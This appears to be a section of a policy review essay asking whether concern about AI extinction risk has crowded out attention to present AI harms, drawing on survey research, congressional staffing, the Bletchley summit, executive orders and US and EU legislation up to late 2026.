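Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that fear of one thing uses up the capacity to fear another. Much of the research on it concerns climate change. The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually good test because it frightened nearly everyone at once for reasons unrelated to the climate.

Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did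 not fall.

Attention may therefore be scarce even if worry isn't. Someone can stay just as worried about biased software while hearing about it and acting on it less often. That fits the headline experiments, which measured worry. It also lends some support to Richards and colleagues' argument about finite resources, which concerns how governments and academics spend their time.

Research on news agendas also points to competition, mostly between unrelated subjects. In 1992 Jian-Hua Zhu proposed a zero-sum theory of the public agenda after studying how the Gulf War, the federal deficit and a recession competed for Americans' attention. Monika Djerf-Pierre studied decades of Swedish television news and found that wars and economic trouble tended to push out environmental stories, while coverage of one environmental problem tended to go with more coverage of others. If AI coverage follows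 the same pattern, stories about extinction mostly displace stories about subjects other than AI.

That condition may well not hold for AI. Environmental problems have the same campaigners and often the same reporters, who can move from acid rain to the ozone layer without changing sides, whereas Bender and Yudkowsky don't share campaigns. Nobody has yet repeated Djerf-Pierre's work on environmental coverage for AI, which would mean counting stories about bias, surveillance, jobs and extinction in the same newspapers from, say, 2020 to 2026. The Hugging Face break-in would be a good event to study, because nobody could have planned coverage around it.

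### From worry to money

Most of the critics' argument concerns institutions, which evidence about individuals doesn't cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat chatbots as if they were human, notes that the headline experiments count against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leave open how institutions set agendas, award funding and choose experts. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. A foundation's program officer might read about extinction every working day, and her decisions affect grants more than the views of thousands of survey participants do.

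Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want stronger action on AI, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have failed to produce sustained public mobilization because people avoid thinking about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth, and find nothing in the story that connects to their own lives. The Argument's poll fits this, since hardly anyone who expected extinction made AI a political priority. If the warnings haven't mobilized people against extinction risk, they are unlikely to have drawn large numbers away from concern about present harms.

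Years of coverage of extinction warnings haven't visibly reduced public concern about present harms either. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to job losses rose by seven points between 2024 and 2026, while the warnings became more common and more alarming. The share might have risen further without the warnings, and a similar caveat applies to the steady grants from Ford and MacArthur.

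Public opinion does strengthen the critics' separate objection about who decides which AI dangers get funded. Donors will probably give at least ten times as much to AI safety as to work on present harms in 2026, while Americans are about twice as likely to see a high risk of mass job losses as of extinction. Nobody elected Moskovitz or Tallinn, and a person who believes that the people affected by a technology should choose which of its dangers come first can reasonably object to that mismatch. Although their grants serve something the public wants, since eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control, the public had no part in choosing how the money is divided.

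A donor could answer that philanthropy is most useful on problems that voters overlook, and that if the public already worries about jobs, politicians have a reason to act without a foundation's help. Even a donor who did follow the polls would help the critics less than they might hope, because she would fund work on hacking, impersonation and lost jobs before bias audits.

None of this is evidence that extinction-risk funding took money from work on present harms, because Americans would have given ABC's pollsters the same answers whatever the donors would otherwise have funded.

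## Whether lawmakers neglect present harms because of extinction risk

Critics are most likely to find crowding out in legislatures, where time is limited. They would have to show that a measure against present harms failed or was weakened because lawmakers were busy with extinction risk or were listening to people who were. Showing that lawmakers talked about extinction and did little about bias would not be enough. To blame philanthropy, critics would also have to show that donors paid for the advice lawmakers heard.

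### Donor-funded staff in Congress

The best evidence for the critics is a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require a license to build advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

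The fellows were part of a larger network. Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and had given $97 million since 2019 to a technology center at Georgetown University. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, wrote a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that focusing Congress on extinction risk could delay action on bias for years. Congress has so little patience for technology, he said, that advocates feel they "get one shot" before it stops paying attention. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, said licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

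Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no particular policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 inviting candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so it is hard to reconcile with the two replies but doesn't flatly contradict them.

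Loi and colleagues see a direct channel of influence in Max Katz, who joined Heinrich's office through the fellowship in 2022, before Schumer chose Heinrich to help lead on AI. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, and his interest in the subject probably explains both why he wanted a fellow and why Schumer chose him. Some fellows also had little to do with AI law. Young's fellow worked on biosecurity, and one at the Senate Commerce Committee spent most of his time on policy related to a law about semiconductors and research.

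The senators' next steps fit the critics' theory poorly. They held nine closed forums on AI in late 2023. One was about doomsday scenarios, and others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap whose most prominent request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense. AI Now and allied groups responded with a "shadow report" that accused the senators of favoring industry. Congress passed neither Blumenthal's licensing plan nor a general law against biased software.

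Congress had also failed to pass a law on present AI harms before extinction risk became a political subject. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to assess the automated systems they use for important decisions, was first introduced in 2019 and again in 2022, and stalled both times. The Horizon fellows' work in 2023 can't have caused the bill to stall in 2019.

Later criticism of Horizon concerned different policies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* mentions the debate over controls on chip exports to China, where effective altruists and national security hawks tend to agree. A donor who pays for congressional staff probably gains influence, and former ethics officials had good reason to ask for fuller disclosure. But nobody has yet named a Horizon fellow who delayed a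 bill on present harms.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

The UK's AI Safety Summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023, is a clearer case of one subject pushing out another. Four of its eight roundtables dealt with risks. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), three of these were about misuse of the most advanced AI, unpredictable leaps in its capability, and loss of control, while the fourth covered all other risks, including crime, elections and inequality. The UK government recorded afterwards that participants had found the first three risks particularly pressing.

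Before the summit opened, more than 100 organizations and experts objected in an open letter to the prime minister, quoted in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories included AI Now, Amnesty International and the main British and American trade union federations. They wrote about people being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan, and complained that the workers and communities most affected had hardly any part in the event.

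The organizers had explained their choice in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that they did not mean to minimize misinformation, bias or mass automation, but that existing international forums and national policies were the best place to deal with them. Because the summit had only about 100 participants, they wanted to avoid duplicating that work.

Part of this reasoning is sound. Instructions for making a pathogen can easily spread across borders, so one country can do little about them alone, while a British court can deal with an employer in Leeds whose software rejects disabled applicants. But the argument depends on domestic authorities addressing harms like the second. The white paper on AI regulation that the organizers referred to asked existing regulators to apply principles such as fairness, but created no new legal duties for them to enforce.

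That white paper came out on 29 March 2023, one week after the pause letter, so ministers must have settled on its light approach before extinction risk became front-page news. The summit probably did take two days of ministers' attention and a lot of press coverage away from the critics, but it can't have caused the weak domestic policy they were unhappy about. Its agenda didn't last either, because the Paris summit of February 2025 gave much more attention to the environment, work and AI in the public interest.

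### Biden's executive order

The strongest single piece of evidence against the distraction claim is the executive order on AI that President Biden signed two days before the British summit began. He signed it at the height of the extinction debate, and x-risk donors had tried hard to influence his government. Yet the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), begins its list of dangers with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation. Its eight guiding principles include support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Loss of control appears mainly in the definition of "dual-use foundation models", which gives a model's ability to evade human oversight through deception as one of three examples of a serious risk.

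That same month, Buolamwini published her claim that extinction fears divert legislative attention. She told Marketplace's *Biden’s executive order aims to limit the harms of AI* (2023) that the order was "quite comprehensive". She didn't complain that extinction risk had displaced other issues in the order, but she wanted more on facial recognition, so that nobody would have to submit a face scan to use a government service, and more for artists whose work AI companies had used without permission.

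Other present-harm advocates reacted in much the same way:

- Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2023) praised its steps against algorithmic discrimination.
- Fight for the Future (2023), a digital rights group, doubted that it would make people safer, especially from police use of AI.
- Senator Ed Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal, in Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden’s AI Executive Order* (2023), thanked the administration for heeding their call to include principles from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

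Venkatasubramanian co-wrote that blueprint. Politico quoted his fear that concern about extinction would crowd out everything else, and seventeen days later the president signed an order that drew on his work.

Critics can still argue that the order treated safety more forcefully than bias. Its main binding duty on private companies required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Politico reported that December that RAND had helped draft this part. Most of the provisions on bias told agencies to write guidance, such as advice from the housing department on software that screens tenants. Guidance is easier to ignore than a legal duty. But the president could use an old defense-production law to demand reports from companies, and he had no equivalent law on biased software, so the difference may owe more to his legal powers than to RAND's donors.

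President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day in office, in January 2025. Brightmine's *Trump's Executive Orders*, a guide for employers, says that agencies had to review everything they had done under it. It also says that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidance on AI in hiring was removed, including a document on software that puts protected groups at a disadvantage. The reporting duty for dangerous models ended with the order, so safeguards against both present harms and extinction risk were lost.

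### Laws by the harm they address

Since then, legislatures have passed laws on both present harms and catastrophic risk. If fear of extinction were crowding out attention to present harms, we would expect laws on catastrophic risk to multiply while bills on present harms failed.

| Law | Harm it addresses | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-developer laws in California, New York and Illinois | Catastrophic risk from the most powerful models | California's took effect in January 2026; New York's does in January 2027 |
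| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones | In force since May 2025 |
| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | Sexual abuse through AI | Applies from December 2026 |
| California's ban on AI-only firing decisions | Unfair dismissal | Adopted after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 |
| EU rules for "high-risk" AI, such as hiring software | Discrimination and unsafe systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
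| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Discrimination by algorithms | Replaced in May 2026, before it took effect, by a law based on notices |

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the dates for the EU. One package of amendments added the ban on intimate imagery and postponed the high-risk rules, so the same legislators advanced one measure against present harms and delayed another.

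Lawmakers support action on some present harms much more readily than on others. Laws against sexual deepfakes have broad support, and the House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. Laws against discrimination have much less success. The likeliest reason is the number of businesses that each law would bind. California's frontier law, which Anthropic endorsed, applies in full only to the handful of developers that train extremely large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Colorado's original act would have bound employers, banks, insurers, landlords and hospitals that used AI for important decisions. Hardly any legitimate business needs to publish sexual images of people without their consent, so the deepfake ban faces little opposition.

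Narrow laws may still make broader ones less likely if a politician who has signed one AI bill feels that he has done enough. Newsom's decisions in autumn 2025 are a small test. He signed the frontier law on 29 September, and two weeks later he vetoed what would have been the first ban on AI-only firing, objecting that it would burden businesses that used even harmless software. But he signed rules for companion chatbots the same day, so he hadn't lost interest in present harms.

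States also pass many AI laws. CCIA, a trade group of technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA uses such numbers to argue that companies face too many rules, so it has a reason to prefer a high count. Even so, three frontier laws are a small part of what state legislatures do, and they probably didn't use up the time for everything else.

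### Who opposed the stalled measures

The opponents of Colorado's AI act were mostly businesses and the federal government. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act, and that the state rewrote it before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

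xAI's lawsuit against the discrimination law looks like ordinary corporate self-defense. xAI sells AI models, the act would have imposed costs on it, and many companies that had never warned of extinction wanted the same outcome. A critic could still argue that Musk, given his ties to the pause letter, connects x-risk philanthropy to the law's defeat.

Other measures have stalled for similar reasons. Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a bill much like Colorado's in March 2025 because he thought it would burden startups. In July 2025, the chief executives of companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral asked the EU to delay the AI Act's main obligations by two years, including both the high-risk rules and the rules on general-purpose models, which cover catastrophic risk. The EU delayed only the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't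 ready.

A 2024 federal privacy bill initially included provisions against algorithmic discrimination. Its sponsors removed them while trying to win over conservatives, and civil rights groups withdrew their support. Republican leaders then stopped the bill anyway. Groups focused on extinction risk had no visible role in the dispute.

The best candidate for a case of crowding out is in California, where legislators considered two major AI bills at the end of their session in August 2024. One, a catastrophic-risk bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, attracted national attention, letters from Hollywood and intense lobbying. The other, AB 2930, would have restricted discrimination by automated systems. Senators narrowed it to employment, and its author then dropped it. AB 2930 might have fared better if reporters and staff had not spent that summer on the catastrophic-risk bill. But the same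 industry groups opposed both bills, and the fight over catastrophic risk may have used up some of the lobbying that they would otherwise have directed at AB 2930.

CCIA's opposition didn't always work. In May 2026 the group asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. He had blocked earlier versions, complaining that they would scare away business. Concern about extinction could still have influenced any of these cases, since a legislator who privately thinks bias is trivial next to extinction needn't say so. But commercial opposition is enough to explain the result in every case.

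### The safety institutes

The UK and US governments each set up an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and both changed direction in 2025. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The government announced that it would concentrate on serious dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In March, Wired reported that researchers working with the US institute had received new instructions, which no longer mentioned "AI fairness" and included a request to reduce "ideological bias" in models. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

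A change of government almost completely explains the American case. The new instructions also left out the phrase "AI safety", and the institute's name no longer includes the word "safety". If safety advocates had been winning at the expense of fairness, they would presumably have kept safety in both. The administration's hostility to work on diversity also affected agencies with no connection to extinction risk, as the removal of the hiring guidance shows.

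The British case is harder to explain that way. Labour took office in July 2024 and left the institute's remit alone for seven months. It announced the change three days after Vance told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, so the government may well have wanted to please Washington. That would explain the timing, but it wouldn't fully explain why the government chose to drop bias from the remit.

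The critics have a point here. Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce on the most advanced models. Its founding plan in 2023 included testing AI's effects on society as well as misuse and loss of control, but the organizers of the Bletchley summit had already said that bias was best handled elsewhere. When ministers looked for something to cut, they could drop the work on bias without touching what the institute was best known for. They couldn't have done that at a body founded to protect people from unfair algorithms.

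So a safety-first agenda probably made this decision easier, though it didn't cause it. The loss may matter, because the institute began with £100 million, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces British discrimination law, gets about £17 million a year for all its work. However, other present harms gained priority, as the new remit also covered fraud and child sexual abuse and the institute gained a team on criminal misuse. The £100 million was also government money, so extinction-risk donors are responsible only to the extent that their grantees persuaded ministers what the institute should do.

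### The fight over state laws

The two sides have cooperated most effectively against a federal ban on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. AI Now's Amba Kak testified against the ban, and more than a hundred civil society groups signed a letter opposing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other safety organizations ran their own campaigns against it, and Amodei criticized it in the New York Times. The ban would have blocked state rules on both extinction risk and biased hiring, so both sides stood to lose from it.

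On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin overstates support for state regulation, because even the ban's champion, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a weaker version but abandoned it the night before the vote, because she feared it would threaten laws that protected children and musicians. The deciding worries were about present harms, and the safety groups probably gained more from the alliance than they contributed.

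In December 2025, President Trump tried again to limit state AI laws, this time by executive order. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years.

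Much of the old alliance against blocking state AI laws held. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported objections from labor unions and consumer advocates. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the block on state laws. He defended state laws on present harms, which his group had not written, arguing that states had done far more than the draft would on child safety and consumer protection.

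But the draft treated the two sides' laws differently. It would have required the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning replaced by new national standards. It described a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data simply as preempted. People who worry about extinction would have exchanged three state laws for a federal one, while people who worry about whose work and data went into a model would have lost their state law.

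The alliance loosened further in July, when Obernolte and Trahan put the catastrophic-risk provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill applies only to developers of very large models and would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place state rules on how businesses use AI, as well as privacy and civil rights laws that apply to everyone. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal plan yet for such checks. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal regulation of AI so far, but doubted that it would fully satisfy safety advocates.

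Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits, so this part of the debate could move quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) also reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. No major bill against algorithmic discrimination has comparable support from both developers and advocates. If Congress passes something on AI soon, it will more likely be about catastrophe than bias, and Venkatasubramanian's fear about the one shot could come true. By September, however, none of the eleven bills that had cleared a House committee had reached the floor.

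Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the bill is changing again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Trahan that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to it. The roundup also lists subjects that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate, including both surveillance by federal agencies and AI companies' safety incidents, so an incoming majority can evidently plan to look at both.

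A more lasting division may come from the proposal to share the work between the states and the federal government. At a panel in December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said states should handle deepfakes, fraud and children's safety while Washington deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, contrasts this with Butler's view that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationwide. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the country's governors had proposed a division like Fiefia's a week earlier.

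The Bletchley organizers used the same reasoning, and it has the same weakness here. If federal law covered extinction risk and left present harms to the states, a worker in a state with no AI law would have federal protection against a model that escaped human control. But if software unfairly rejected her job application, she would have to rely on general civil rights law, enforced by an agency that has withdrawn its guidance on the subject.
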